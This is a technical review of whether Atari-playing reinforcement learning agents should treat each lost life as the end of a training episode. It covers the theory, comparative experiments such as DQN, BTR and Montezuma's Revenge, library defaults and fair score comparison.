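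The larger gap in value between living and dying also makes mistakes less likely. DQN picks the action with the highest Q-value, so a small error in one estimate can change its choice. Roderick and colleagues give an example where two actions have true values of 2 and 3. A network that estimates them at 0 and 1 chooses correctly, while one that estimates them at 2 and 1 chooses wrongly, even though its estimates are closer to the truth on average. If each estimate can be off by up to 1, the network may choose wrongly between living and dying when the gap is 1.30, but never when it is 5.

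One study compared the Q-values of its best Breakout network with those of a network that performed badly late in training. When the ball was far from the paddle, every action had nearly the same value, and the two networks chose different actions. When only a move to the left could save the ball, and missing it would end the episode, the values were much further apart.

White's taxi problem offers some further support for splitting a long task into parts. With a constant discount factor and no cut-off, the taxi should in theory have found the best route. But the differences between directions were so small compared with the long sum of future penalties that rounding errors led to a worse route. White suggests that subtasks could make it easier to judge each decision locally. A single life is a natural subtask, although White did not test Atari games.

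### What the flag hides

Castro and colleagues, citing earlier work on exploration, note that an agent trained with life-loss termination cannot learn the true consequences of losing a life. In the worked example, the true loss was 1.30 points, but the agent learned a loss of 5.

The agent also cannot learn that deaths have different consequences, because the target gives every death a future value of 0. A death may send the player back to the start of a level or lose only two seconds, and it may use up the last spare life or leave three. The agent still learns what the next life is worth, but the end-of-episode flag prevents it from connecting that value to the decisions that led there. An agent that could collect a valuable object just before dying, or choose a better place to restart from, would get credit only for the points it scored at the time.

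### Does the rule break the Markov property?

Roderick and colleagues raise a different objection. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state and action are enough to determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. They argue that life-loss termination breaks this assumption because each episode's starting state depends on how the agent played earlier. In Breakout, for example, an agent that broke many bricks in one life starts the next with few left.

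The observation about Breakout is right, but it does not show that the Markov property fails. The property concerns what happens after a given state, and the flag does not change how the game works. Under either rule, the next screen depends on the ball, the paddle, the remaining bricks and the agent's action.

White leaves the environment as it is and lets the discount factor vary from step to step, instead of adding an artificial state at the end of an episode. In a chain of three states, moving right from the last state takes the agent back to the first, and the discount factor for that step is 0. The returns are the same as with the artificial state, and the agent continues. A lost life works the same way. The game moves from the death to the next life by its own rules, and the target for that step has a discount factor of 0. This leaves the game Markovian if it already was.

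The rule changes the distribution of starting states. In a standard episodic task, the designer fixes this distribution in advance, for example by always starting from a full wall of bricks, but with life-loss termination the agent's earlier lives help to determine it. The average return per life is therefore a poor measure of skill, because an agent that clears most of the wall in its first life may earn less in its second than a weaker agent would.

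The change in starting states has little effect on the Q-values themselves. The best action in a state does not depend on how often episodes begin there, so an agent with a separate, accurate estimate for every state would learn the same policy from any mixture of starting states that covered them all. A neural network shares its capacity between states and fits the common ones better, so the mixture can affect what it learns. But the mixture of states in DQN's replay memory also depends on the agent's play when episodes end only at game over.

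Life-loss termination can make the agent's problem more nearly Markovian. DQN's input is only the last four frames, which in some games may not show how many lives remain. Identical frames can then lead to different futures, because the same mistake ends the game on the last life but causes only a two-second delay on earlier ones. In the worked example with five lives of 400 decisions, a network that could not tell the lives apart would learn the average of the five outcomes, about 2.9, which matches none of them. Under life-loss termination the outcome is always 0, so four frames are enough to predict it.

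## Did the rule improve play?

In most direct comparisons, agents trained with life-loss termination learned faster or reached higher final scores in at least some games. The clearest exception is Montezuma's Revenge, where one agent scored far less with the rule. Researchers make these comparisons by training the same agent on the same game with and without the rule and comparing the average scores. Good comparisons repeat the training several times, because two agents with identical settings can end up with quite different scores by chance.

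Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2018, and later agents play far better. In Seaquest, a DQN trained with the rule averaged 6,309 points in 2017, while BTR, the agent introduced in *Beyond The Rainbow*, reached 428,263 without it. The older results show how the rule affected DQN and its first successors, but they may not carry over to stronger agents.

### DQN in Breakout and Seaquest

Roderick and colleagues compared the two rules when they rebuilt DQN. They trained each agent for 50 million steps, which is about 39 days of play, and tested it every 250,000 steps.

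In Breakout, the agent trained with life-loss termination improved much faster at first. About halfway through training, the agent trained with game-over termination reached similar scores, but its results varied much more from test to test. In Seaquest, the agent with life-loss termination scored significantly higher throughout training.

Roderick and colleagues point out that Seaquest is the more complex game, with more moving objects and longer episodes. This fits the idea that the rule helps by shortening the chain of estimates, since longer episodes have longer chains.

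They do not state how many times they trained each agent, so chance could explain part of the difference. DQN's scores fluctuate even when the training setup stays the same. Roderick and colleagues describe a Breakout agent that averages over 400 points and then, after another long stretch of training, only about 200. The Seaquest gap lasted throughout training, but one lucky or unlucky run could also produce a lasting gap.

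Their results with the rule also differed from DeepMind's. Their best network averaged 339 points in Breakout, against 401 for the original DQN, and 6,309 in Seaquest, against 5,286. They attribute these differences to the learning rate and to a variant of the optimisation method, which adjusts the network's weights. Both versions of the agent used life-loss termination, yet their scores differed by 15 to 20%. If the rule had an effect of that size, it would be hard to detect by comparing scores from different papers.

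Seaquest gives more support than Breakout to their view that the rule is essential for matching DeepMind's scores, because in Breakout the agent without the rule eventually caught up on average.

### DQN's successors

Castro and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2018 with DQN and two of its successors, C51 and Rainbow. In their software, switching between the rules takes one line in a settings file, so they could leave everything else unchanged. They averaged five training runs for each condition.

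They found that the rule can make a "dramatic difference" to the reported score, though a smaller one for DQN. It improved scores in some of the simpler games. They do not explain why DQN gained less. One possible reason is that treating a death as terminal penalizes an agent more when it expects a higher score, so stronger agents receive a stronger signal from each death.

In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues (2019) left the rule out of their main agent, R2D2, which has a recurrent network.

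### A stronger agent

The most recent of these comparisons is in the 2024 paper *Beyond The Rainbow*. Its agent, BTR, extends Rainbow with six later improvements, including a larger network. For the main results, the researchers trained BTR without any signal for lost lives. They also trained a version with "life information", in which the replay memory stores a terminal flag at each lost life while the game continues.

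They compared the two versions on Atari-5, a set of five games chosen because their scores closely track those on the full collection. Each agent trained for 200 million frames, with three training runs per game. The table shows the average scores.

| Game | Without the flag | With the flag | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 168,340 | 445,827 | +165% |
| Double Dunk | 23 | 23 | 0% |
| Name This Game | 27,917 | 28,834 | +3% |
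| Phoenix | 427,481 | 589,662 | +38% |
| Q\*bert | 42,927 | 130,348 | +204% |

The flag made no difference in Double Dunk, as expected, because that basketball game has no lives. In the other four games it raised the score, with gains ranging from 3% to a tripling.

The paper uses a human-normalised score, on which 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. It summarises the results with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarter. With only five games, this is the average of the middle three. The interquartile mean was 7.74 without the flag and 12.18 with it, an increase of 57%.

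This effect is large compared with those of BTR's other features. Rainbow with only the larger network scored 6.3 on the same scale, so the other improvements together added about 1.4. The life-loss flag added about 4.4 without any change to the network or the learning algorithm.

BTR's higher discount factor, 0.997 against DQN's 0.99, may be part of the reason. Raising the discount factor increases the return lost through a death far more when episodes end at each lost life than when they end at game over. The paper did not test the flag at other discount factors, so this remains a guess.

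Another possible reason is that strong agents have more to lose from a single mistake. In Phoenix, BTR averaged about 330,000 points when it always chose the action it rated highest, 194,000 when it acted at random 1% of the time, and 94,000 when it did so 3% of the time. The researchers trained these agents without the flag. A flag that widens the gap in value between safe and fatal actions might make such mistakes rarer, although it could not protect an agent from actions it is forced to take at random.

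These figures come from only three training runs per game, and the scores are from the best test during training, which hides any later decline. The sample of five games is also small and includes none where the agent rarely finds a reward.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid of 24 rooms filled with traps. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. Points are rare, so an agent that explores by occasionally pressing random buttons almost never finds any.

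Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, gave agents an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. The reward shrank as the estimated number of times the agent had seen similar screens grew. After 50 million frames, a DQN agent with this bonus had visited 15 rooms, compared with two for a DQN agent without it.

They also added the bonus to A3C, an algorithm in which several copies of an agent play at the same time and train a shared network. They trained the resulting algorithm, A3C+, with and without life-loss termination, in both a deterministic and a stochastic version of the game. The stochastic version replaces the agent's chosen action with the previous action a quarter of the time. The table shows the reported average scores after 200 million frames.

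| Version of the game | Life-loss termination | Game-over termination |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 142.50 | 1,127.05 |
| Deterministic | 273.70 | 273.70 |

In the stochastic version, the agent trained without the rule scored almost eight times as much as the agent trained with it. Their best scores were 3,600 and 500. Bellemare and colleagues call the finding anecdotal and do not say how many runs it comes from. They also say the rule helped agents achieve high scores in some other games.

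The deterministic results are probably unusable because the two agents' averages match to two decimal places. That is very unlikely for separately trained agents, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

The stochastic result also has a problem, because the paper's text and its longer table of scores for 58 games conflict. According to the text, the researchers trained the agents in the table's stochastic column without the rule. But the A3C+ score for Montezuma's Revenge in that column is 142.50, which the text gives as the score with the rule.

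The column may come from agents trained with the rule after all, or the two stochastic scores may be swapped in the text. The first is more likely, because a swap would contradict the researchers' conclusion that the rule hurt the agent. Either way, this result is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

The error also makes it hard to tell from the longer table how the rule affected play in other games. The table's other column gives scores for the deterministic version with life-loss termination. DQN averaged 259 points in Breakout in the deterministic column and 86 in the stochastic one, but in River Raid it averaged 2,365 and 8,935, respectively. The columns differ in how predictable the game is, and possibly also in the rule, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects.

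### Why the rule can hurt exploration

Bellemare and colleagues found the gap in Montezuma's Revenge unsurprising because losing a life in most games is very different from starting a new episode. The game continues after a death, and the agent may still have rooms left to explore, but an agent trained with the rule learns as if it could no longer reach them.

This matters most when the agent must take risks to find new rewards. Suppose the agent can stay in rooms it knows, where its future rewards are worth 0.5, or try to pass a trap that blocks the way to a new room worth 3. It gets past the trap one time in ten and otherwise dies. As in the earlier worked example, the agent is back in the rooms it knows 30 decisions after a death, so at the time of the death its future rewards are worth 0.99³⁰ × 0.5 = 0.37.

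Under game-over termination, trying the trap once is worth

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.37 = 0.63

which is more than the 0.5 from staying. Under life-loss termination, the second term disappears and the attempt is worth only 0.30, so the agent should stay where it is.

An agent that tries the trap with each of its five lives has a 41% chance of getting through at least once. An agent that avoids the trap collects little or no experience of the new room, so it cannot learn that the room is worth more than it estimated. Pohlen and colleagues describe agents trained with the rule as risk averse, and in a game like this, avoiding risk can also prevent an agent from ever finding the rewards.

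The rule also removes credit for progress that leads to reward in the next life. A reward of 1 collected 60 decisions after a death has a discounted value of 0.55 at the time of the death, but under life-loss termination the decisions before the death that made the reward possible get no credit for it.

The rule discourages risk only if the agent predicts some reward from its next life, and an agent that has never found a reward predicts almost none. This may be why, in the 2016 experiments, agents without an exploration bonus scored close to zero in Montezuma's Revenge both with and without the rule. A3C averaged 0.06 and 0.17 in the two conditions, and DQN averaged 0.02 and 0. BTR, a much stronger agent trained without the rule, also scored 0 there without an exploration bonus.

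The exploration bonus changes this, because A3C+ counts the bonus as a reward. The bonus is 0.1 for a screen the agent has never seen and 0.001 after about 100 visits. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady supply of new screens would be worth 10, while a steady supply of familiar ones would be worth 0.1. The terminal flag therefore removes a lot of expected reward when the agent expects to see many new screens in its next life. The bonus still rewards the agent for entering new rooms, but the flag increases the penalty for dying on the way.

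Difficult exploration alone does not predict that the rule will hurt. Bellemare and colleagues divided the Atari games that are hard to explore into those with frequent rewards and those with rare ones. Q\*bert is in the first group, and BTR's score on it tripled with the rule. The evidence of harm comes only from Montezuma's Revenge, which is in the second group with Pitfall!, Private Eye and Venture.

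### Comparing different agents

The rule's proportional effect on scores varies between agents and games, so researchers can reach different conclusions about which agent is best depending on the rule they use.

BTR's researchers compared their agent with PQN, which trains much faster and whose published scores came from training with life information. PQN scored 3.86 on Atari-5 after 400 million frames. BTR scored 7.74 without life information, about twice as high, and 12.18 with it, more than three times as high. The second comparison is fairer because both agents had the same information about lives. The researchers concluded that scores from agents with life information are not comparable with scores from agents without it.

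Castro and colleagues found that even the ranking of agents can change with the training settings. In Seaquest, C51 was far ahead of DQN, Rainbow and IQN when each agent used its published settings, which included life-loss termination. With their framework's default settings, which use game-over termination, IQN was ahead from early in training. They also changed several other settings, including the stochastic repetition of actions, so the rule may not be responsible for the new order.

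The rule did not change the conclusion of *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024), which studied a method in which ten agents learn from a shared replay memory. At the start of each episode, the program picks one agent at random to play until the episode ends. The paper found that each agent usually played worse than a single agent trained alone, apparently because only about a tenth of its training data came from its own play.

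Life-loss termination might have reduced this problem, because with shorter episodes the agents take turns more often and no agent controls the game for a long stretch while the others wait. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the rule switched on, using five training runs, and the individual agents still did worse than the single agent. They were testing whether their finding held under both rules, and did not report whether the rule improved any agent's score.

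The rule could matter most in research on agents that learn from very little play. In the Atari 100k benchmark, an agent has 100,000 decisions to learn from, or a little under two hours of play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced the agent DreamerV3, compares how researchers trained different agents on this benchmark. Some agents used life information and others did not, but the comparison does not measure how much this changed their published scores.

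The older experiments provide little evidence about the Atari 100k benchmark. Roderick and colleagues ran their first test after 250,000 steps, when an agent in that benchmark would already have finished training. DQN also acts at random for its first 50,000 steps, before it starts learning. The faster start in Breakout suggests that the rule could help when data is scarce. But an agent that has barely learned to score predicts little reward from its next life, so the benefit would have to come mainly from having more steps with a fixed, known target.

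### Higher scores and fewer deaths

All these comparisons measure the agent's score, and none includes how often it dies. A higher score could mean that the agent survives longer or that it scores faster while alive.

For example, suppose an agent has five lives of 400 decisions each and earns 0.05 points per decision, for a score of 100 per game. If training with the rule raises its score to 150, it may have become better at avoiding death, with lives that last 50% longer and the same rate of scoring. But it could also score 150 without getting better at avoiding death, if its lives stayed the same length and it earned 0.075 points per decision.

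Counting the deaths in each game would not settle the question either, because in a game with five lives and no bonus lives, every player who reaches game over has lost exactly five. Deaths per minute of play would be a useful measure, since a careful player's lives last longer than a reckless one's. Researchers would also need to account for games that stop at a time limit. BTR's games could last at most 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes, and an agent that reaches this limit may have lost several lives or none.

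Even a measure of survival would not show why the agent survives. In a side test for *AtariBench*, researchers added a warning to the Phoenix instructions that the model would lose a life if a bomb hit it. A model that then dodges bombs may be following the warning.

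## Why was the rule advised against, and who still uses it?

In 2017, Machado and colleagues advised researchers to end training episodes only when the game is over, mainly because a general agent should not need game-specific information such as the life count. Other researchers have since repeated the advice or added reasons for it. Some popular software follows the advice and some does not, so new papers still include agents trained under either rule.

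### The recommendation

Machado and colleagues were responding to a wider problem. Hundreds of papers had used the ALE under differing experimental conditions. Retraining an older agent took a lot of computation, so researchers often compared its published score with their own agent's score, even if the two had trained under different conditions. Machado and colleagues discuss five such differences, starting with when an episode ends. They write that each may be harmless on its own, but that ignoring them makes direct comparisons unreliable.

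They give two reasons for ending episodes only at game over. The first is that the ALE tests general ability, so an agent should do well in as many games as possible without game-specific information. Ideally, they write, researchers would test agents on entirely new problems, which might have no life counter. An agent that relied on one would then have to learn without it.

The second reason Machado and colleagues give is that the rule's usefulness is "questionable". They accept that it could teach an agent to avoid death, but they cite the 2016 finding by Bellemare and colleagues that it lowered an agent's score in Montezuma's Revenge. They report no test of their own in the section that advises against the rule, though they did test another of their proposals, sticky actions, in which the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one.

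The evidence against the rule was therefore a single anecdotal result, and BTR's later gains with the life-loss flag weaken the second reason further. The first reason applies whether or not the flag raises scores, but fair comparison is a bigger problem if it does.

Marc Bellemare co-wrote the recommendation against the rule, as well as the 2015 DQN paper and the 2016 study. He also led the 2017 paper that introduced C51, which used life-loss termination.

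### Is a life count game-specific knowledge?

The ALE supplies the score, the game-over signal and the life count. Researchers need the first two to define the task, but not the life count, because two players who finish with the same score rank equally, however long each life lasted. Ending an episode when a life is lost therefore gives the agent a hint about how to do well at the task. The objection is to that hint, since agents already learn from more than the screen when they use the score and the game-over signal.

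Roderick and colleagues defended the rule by comparing agents with people. People new to a game already know from other games and everyday life that losing a life is bad, while DQN starts without that knowledge. On this view, the rule only makes up for the agent's disadvantage.

However, a person who loses the first of five lives knows that the game continues, whereas the flag trains the agent as if nothing followed. Showing the agent the number of lives left and keeping the next life in the learning target would be closer to what a person knows. This would still use game-specific information, but the agent could learn the consequences of a death.

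Game-specific information is also a matter of degree. Most Atari agents act only every few frames and see several frames at once, and Machado and colleagues describe both practices without advising against them. Both are the same in every game and leave the rewards unchanged. Reward clipping is harder to defend on those grounds because it can change which policy is best. Pohlen and colleagues stopped both clipping rewards and ending episodes at each lost life.

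### Demonstrations and other domains

Pohlen and colleagues also had a practical reason to drop the rule. Their agent learned partly from recordings of an expert human player, which supplied a quarter of the steps in each training batch. The expert kept playing after losing a life. The team therefore ended a training episode only at game over or after 50,000 steps, following the practice used for an earlier agent that learned from demonstrations.

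Applying the rule only to the agent's own games would have given the network conflicting targets. The target for a death in the agent's game would have left out rewards from the next life, while the target for the same death in a recording would have included them. Marking the expert's deaths as episode ends too would have removed this conflict but could have created another, because the program also trained the network to prefer the expert's actions in the best recorded game. If the expert had given up a life to score more later, the network would have learned to copy that move while its targets left out the later reward that justified it.

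Pohlen and colleagues' other objection, that the rule makes agents risk averse, applies with or without demonstrations. They wrote in 2018 that most researchers who trained agents on the ALE still used the rule.

Kapturowski and colleagues left the rule out of R2D2 to keep the agent general across domains. They trained it on Atari games and on DeepMind Lab, a collection of three-dimensional tasks where the rule does not apply.

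### Fair comparison

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) objected that ending episodes when a life is lost can help an agent learn to avoid death, which makes comparisons with agents that lack this signal unfair. They proposed SABER, a standard set of conditions that forbids life information in both training and testing. SABER also gives the agent all 18 actions in every game, because a list of only the actions that work in a particular game is also game-specific knowledge.

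To measure the effect of such conditions, they retrained Rainbow according to Machado and colleagues' guidelines and scored it on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record. The table compares the results with Rainbow's original scores, both after 200 million frames of training and with games of up to 30 minutes.

| Measure | Original Rainbow | Rainbow retrained under the guidelines |
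|---|---|---|
| Median score | 4.20% | 2.61% |
| Mean score | 24.10% | 17.09% |
| Games above the world record | 2 | 1 |

The median fell by 1.59 percentage points, almost as much as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both were trained under the same conditions. A researcher who ignored the training conditions could therefore mistake the effect of a rule change for several years of progress.

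Removing life information may explain only part of the drop in scores, because Toromanoff and colleagues also added sticky actions and allowed all 18 actions. They averaged scores during training, whereas the original Rainbow paper reported the score of the best version of the agent. Most of their results come from a single training run per game. In separate tests, Castro and colleagues found that sticky actions alone usually lowered scores.

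*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) also recommended ending episodes only at game over. Fan followed Machado and colleagues in arguing that ending episodes when a life is lost makes agents value their lives more and relies on game-specific knowledge that does not belong in the benchmark. Fan did not test the rule separately.

Roderick and colleagues offered another defence of the rule, that it saves training time. This mattered to researchers with little hardware. Toromanoff and colleagues estimated that training an agent on one game took about a week on one graphics processor, and that all 61 games would take more than a year.

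But researchers also compare how fast agents learn. Toromanoff and colleagues asked for scores after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, and Fan proposed dividing an agent's score by the number of frames it trained on. If the rule helps an agent learn faster, it improves the agent's results on both measures. Saving time is a good reason to use the rule in an experiment, but not to leave it out of the report.

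### Which software uses the rule by default?

Many researchers use a library's code for handling lives, and unless they change its default setting, that setting determines whether a lost life counts as the end of an episode.

Castro and colleagues turned life-loss termination off by default in Dopamine, citing Machado and colleagues' guidelines, even though the setting had raised some scores in their own experiments. They did not adopt every guideline, since Dopamine kept the shorter action list that its game interface provided.

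The Farama Foundation, which maintains both the ALE and Gymnasium, also leaves the rule off. As of November 2026, a note in Gymnasium's Atari code states that Machado and colleagues do not recommend it. Farama's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* covers a newer tool that runs many games in parallel. The tool has one option that ends the episode at a lost life and another that sends a termination signal but continues the game. Both are off by default. According to the guide, anyone who uses the second option must report it because it significantly affects training performance.

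EnvPool, another program for running games in parallel, has the rule off by default too, although its documentation describes the rule as helpful for estimating values. A separate option, also off by default, sets the discount factor to 0 when the agent loses a life.

Stable-Baselines3 gives the same reason for the rule but has it on by default, according to its *atari wrappers* page.

DI-engine's *Atari* page lists a setting called "episode_life", which the library uses in training but not in evaluation. According to the page, the setting ends an episode when no lives are left. But the page lists it among changes to the original game, where the episode already ends at that point, so the setting probably ends the episode at each lost life.

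The rule also appears in a problem report on GitHub from a user of CleanRL, a collection of short, self-contained training programs. The user was trying to reproduce results for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The settings came from a blog post on how to implement PPO and included life-loss termination and no sticky actions.

The table summarises the defaults that the libraries' own documentation describes.

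| Software | Training episode ends at | Reason or warning given |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Game over | Follows Machado and colleagues |
| Gymnasium | Game over | Machado and colleagues do not recommend the rule |
| ALE vector environment | Game over | Users must report the life-loss signal |
| EnvPool | Game over | The rule helps value estimation |
| Stable-Baselines3 | Life loss | The rule helps value estimation |
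| DI-engine | Probably life loss | None |

The recommendation has most influenced software from people close to the ALE. Bellemare, who helped create the ALE, co-wrote the Dopamine paper, and the Farama Foundation now maintains the ALE. The rule has lasted longer in software descended from OpenAI Baselines, such as Stable-Baselines3.

By default, the ALE's own vector environment and EnvPool end episodes only at game over, as advised, but they leave off the sticky actions that Machado and colleagues recommended for adding randomness. Stable-Baselines3 also has sticky actions off by default.

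Stable-Baselines3 and Gymnasium also implement the option differently, though both call it "terminal_on_life_loss". After a lost life, Stable-Baselines3 continues the same game, while Gymnasium's reset restarts the whole game, so the agent never plays beyond its first life.

### What recent papers do

Papers from the past few years differ on whether to end a training episode when the agent loses a life. The 2026 papers on *ANO* and repulsive population policy gradients use this rule, while BTR's main results in 2024 came from agents trained without it.

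In other papers it is harder to tell whether the rule was used. In *Endpoint Replay*, Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) tested a way to shrink the replay memory on 12 Atari games. Their list of environment settings includes sticky actions, the 30-minute limit and the shorter action list, but does not mention lives. They took their agent's settings from Dopamine, which ends episodes at game over by default, so they probably did the same.

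The omission does little harm to Panahi and colleagues' main conclusion, because they trained every agent in the comparison themselves and scaled the scores in each game between the worst and best runs in their own experiment. It would matter to a researcher who wanted to compare their raw scores with those in another paper.

Agents that learn from only 100,000 decisions also differ in whether they use the rule, as the DreamerV3 comparison showed. DIAMOND, one such agent, trains inside a learned simulation of the game. TorchWM, a separate software library, includes an example of DIAMOND-style training in which each lost life ends the episode. Researchers compare these agents after the same short period of play, so their scores fully reflect any early advantage from the rule.

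### Comparing published scores

If another group had added only the life-loss flag to BTR, renamed the agent and compared it with BTR's main results, the renamed agent would have appeared to triple the score in Q\*bert, even though it had no new learning method.

Review papers can have the same problem when they collect scores from many sources. Fan recommends game-over termination but ranks Rainbow, whose published settings used life-loss termination, alongside R2D2, which did not use it in its main results. Fan lists the agents' settings in an appendix, so readers can see the differences, but the rankings do not correct for them.

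Using game-over termination for every agent does not make all scores comparable, because researchers also disagree about when to stop a game that has not ended. The benchmark of Machado and colleagues stopped games after five minutes, while Fan recommends 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues argue against any limit on normal play, but in practice they stop a game after 100 hours or after five minutes without a reward. In easy games such as Atlantis, a strong agent may never die, so its score depends almost entirely on the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues estimate that such an agent would score six times as much in 30 minutes as in five.

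One solution is to train every agent under the same conditions. If that takes too much compute, researchers can train their own agent under both rules, as BTR's researchers did on five games, and compare each result with published scores from the same rule. This roughly doubles the compute needed to train the new agent but avoids retraining the older ones. It only works if the older papers stated which rule they used.

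## Do agents avoid dying when the rule is switched off?

Agents trained with game-over termination often learn to stay alive for a long time, but some learn to give up lives on purpose. Which behavior an agent learns depends mainly on what it loses by dying and how soon it loses it.

### High scores without the rule

Kapturowski and colleagues trained the main version of R2D2 with episodes that ended only at game over, not at each lost life. In Seaquest, the agent averaged 999,996.7 points, about 24 times the human reference score of 42,054.7. That average is so close to a million that the agent probably reached the highest score the game can display in nearly every game. In Ms. Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze, it averaged 42,281.7 points, about six times the human score of 6,951.6. An agent that kept running into sharks or ghosts would normally reach game over long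 before scoring this much.

R2D2's Seaquest score also limits how many times it can have died. A player starts with four submarines and gets one more for every 10,000 points, so a game of just under a million points includes at most 103. R2D2 therefore scored at least 9,700 points per submarine lost. The DQN that Roderick and colleagues trained with life-loss termination averaged 6,309 points from four submarines, or about 1,600 each.

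But this calculation can never prove more than 10,000 points per submarine, because the agent gains a new one every 10,000 points. An agent that loses a submarine every 10,000 points can keep playing indefinitely and may score the same as one that never dies. The human reference score works out at about 5,300 points per submarine if the player used all eight. R2D2's total is 24 times as high, but the score alone doesn't prove that it earned even twice as many points per submarine.

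The score also depends on how fast a player earns points. Sharks in Seaquest are worth more later in the game, so an agent can earn more per life without surviving any longer.

The Phoenix test in *AtariBench* shows that a score can reveal little about whether a player is trying to stay alive. Two models played until game over, with and without an instruction to avoid bombs. The researchers then sorted 100 samples of each model's written reasoning by whether they focused on survival, scoring or, in a few cases, neither.

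| Model | Instruction to avoid bombs | Focused on survival | Focused on scoring | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 19 | 76 | 177.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 25 | 68 | 195.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 34 | 59 | 239.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 16 | 80 | 243.8 |

The instruction made Flash's reasoning slightly more concerned with survival and Pro's much less so, yet both average scores rose. The rises may be due to chance, since Flash's average in a comparable set of 30 Phoenix games had a standard error of 19.5 points, more than either increase. Neither model had learned by playing the games, so the test shows only that score and concern for survival can change independently.

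### Learning without a game-over signal

Some agents learn without even a signal for the end of the game. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves a real Atari joystick while a camera films the screen. Markers around the picture show its position and whether the latest reward was −1, 0 or +1. No marker shows a lost life or the end of a game, so the agent probably learned from one unbroken stream of play.

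The agent improved at all six games tested, including Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. Each run lasted five and a half hours, and the researchers repeated each game at least four times with consistent results.

Javed and colleagues measured average reward per step, which is an even weaker indicator of survival than score per game. An agent that dies, starts a new game and goes on scoring can keep a high average, because it loses only the time in which it cannot score.

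That lost time can still matter a lot. The robot's agent multiplies future rewards by 0.99 for every frame it receives, at 30 frames a second, so a reward two seconds away counts for 55% of its value. If the agent earns nothing for two seconds after a death and then scores as before, dying reduces the value of its future rewards by 45%, compared with 26% in the earlier worked example, where the agent made 15 decisions a second. This gives it a reason to avoid dying even if nothing in its training marks a death. The researchers did not count deaths, so whether it did avoid them is unknown.

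### Avoiding death without a score

An agent can also learn to avoid death without being rewarded for its score. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games.

In their method, one network turns each screen into a short list of numbers, and another predicts the next list from the current screen and the agent's action. The agent's reward is the prediction error. Events the agent has met many times become predictable and give little reward, so it gets the most reward by reaching situations it cannot yet predict. The researchers used the game's score only to measure the results.

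Burda and colleagues also removed the end-of-episode signal, because it can reveal what the game's designers want. The curiosity reward is never negative, so if it stopped when an episode ended, the agent would have a reason to prolong the game even if the rest of the game held nothing new. They point out that in Breakout, a reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough to produce a high score. Kostrikov and colleagues saw the same effect in the simulated robot Hopper.

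Without the end-of-episode signal, the learning target always includes the estimated value of the next state, even if that state is the first screen of a new game. Death therefore no longer has a fixed value of 0. Burda and colleagues describe it as "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring". Martin and colleagues proved that the behavior of agents that can die depends on the reward range, and removing the signal also removes this dependence.

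The agents still avoided dying. Burda and colleagues explain that running out of lives sends the agent back to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, each broken brick makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated, and so more interesting to the agent, but running out of lives restores the full wall.

Suppose unfamiliar play gives an average curiosity reward of 0.5 per decision and familiar play gives 0.1. After game over, the agent needs 200 decisions to get back to unfamiliar play. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying alive is worth

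0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

and game over costs

(0.5 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 34.6

which is 69% of the value of staying alive. If the agent loses a life but has others left, the broken bricks stay broken. It might then lose only two seconds of unfamiliar play, which costs 10.4, or 21%. The researchers' explanation therefore gives the agent a strong reason to avoid losing its last life and a much weaker one to avoid losing the others.

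The evidence for avoidance is also limited. Burda and colleagues state that the agents avoided dying, but they measured episode length in eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros. and did not count lost lives. Longer episodes can have other causes. In Pong, which has no lives, episodes grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent had learned to keep the ball bouncing instead of winning points.

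The curiosity-driven agents scored more than random play in roughly 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the first network represented the screen, but in a few, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they could do worse. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers often place new sights further into a game to guide players onward, so an agent that looks for novelty also makes progress. In games where novelty and progress don't go together, curiosity may give the agent little reason to stay alive.

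### Spending lives in Montezuma's Revenge

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, reported an agent that did the opposite. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, is for games where rewards are hard to find. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, chooses one, returns to it and explores from there.

One version, policy-based Go-Explore, trains a network to make the return journey by playing the game. The network follows a recorded route in stages, receiving a reward of 1 for each stage it reaches and 3 for the last one. It also receives the game's points, limited to between −2 and 2 per step.

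In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards and to return to a room's entrance more quickly. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that the agent received no penalty for losing a life.

Dying can be the better choice for the agent. Suppose the next stage of the route is at the entrance, which is 60 decisions away on foot, but the agent would reappear there 30 decisions after a death. The agent's discount factor was 0.99, so the reward of 1 for reaching that stage is worth 0.55 if it walks and 0.74 if it dies. Losing the life also brings game over closer, but if game over is still a minute away, each point the agent loses as a result counts for only about 0.0001. Under life-loss termination, dying would be worth 0, so the agent would walk.

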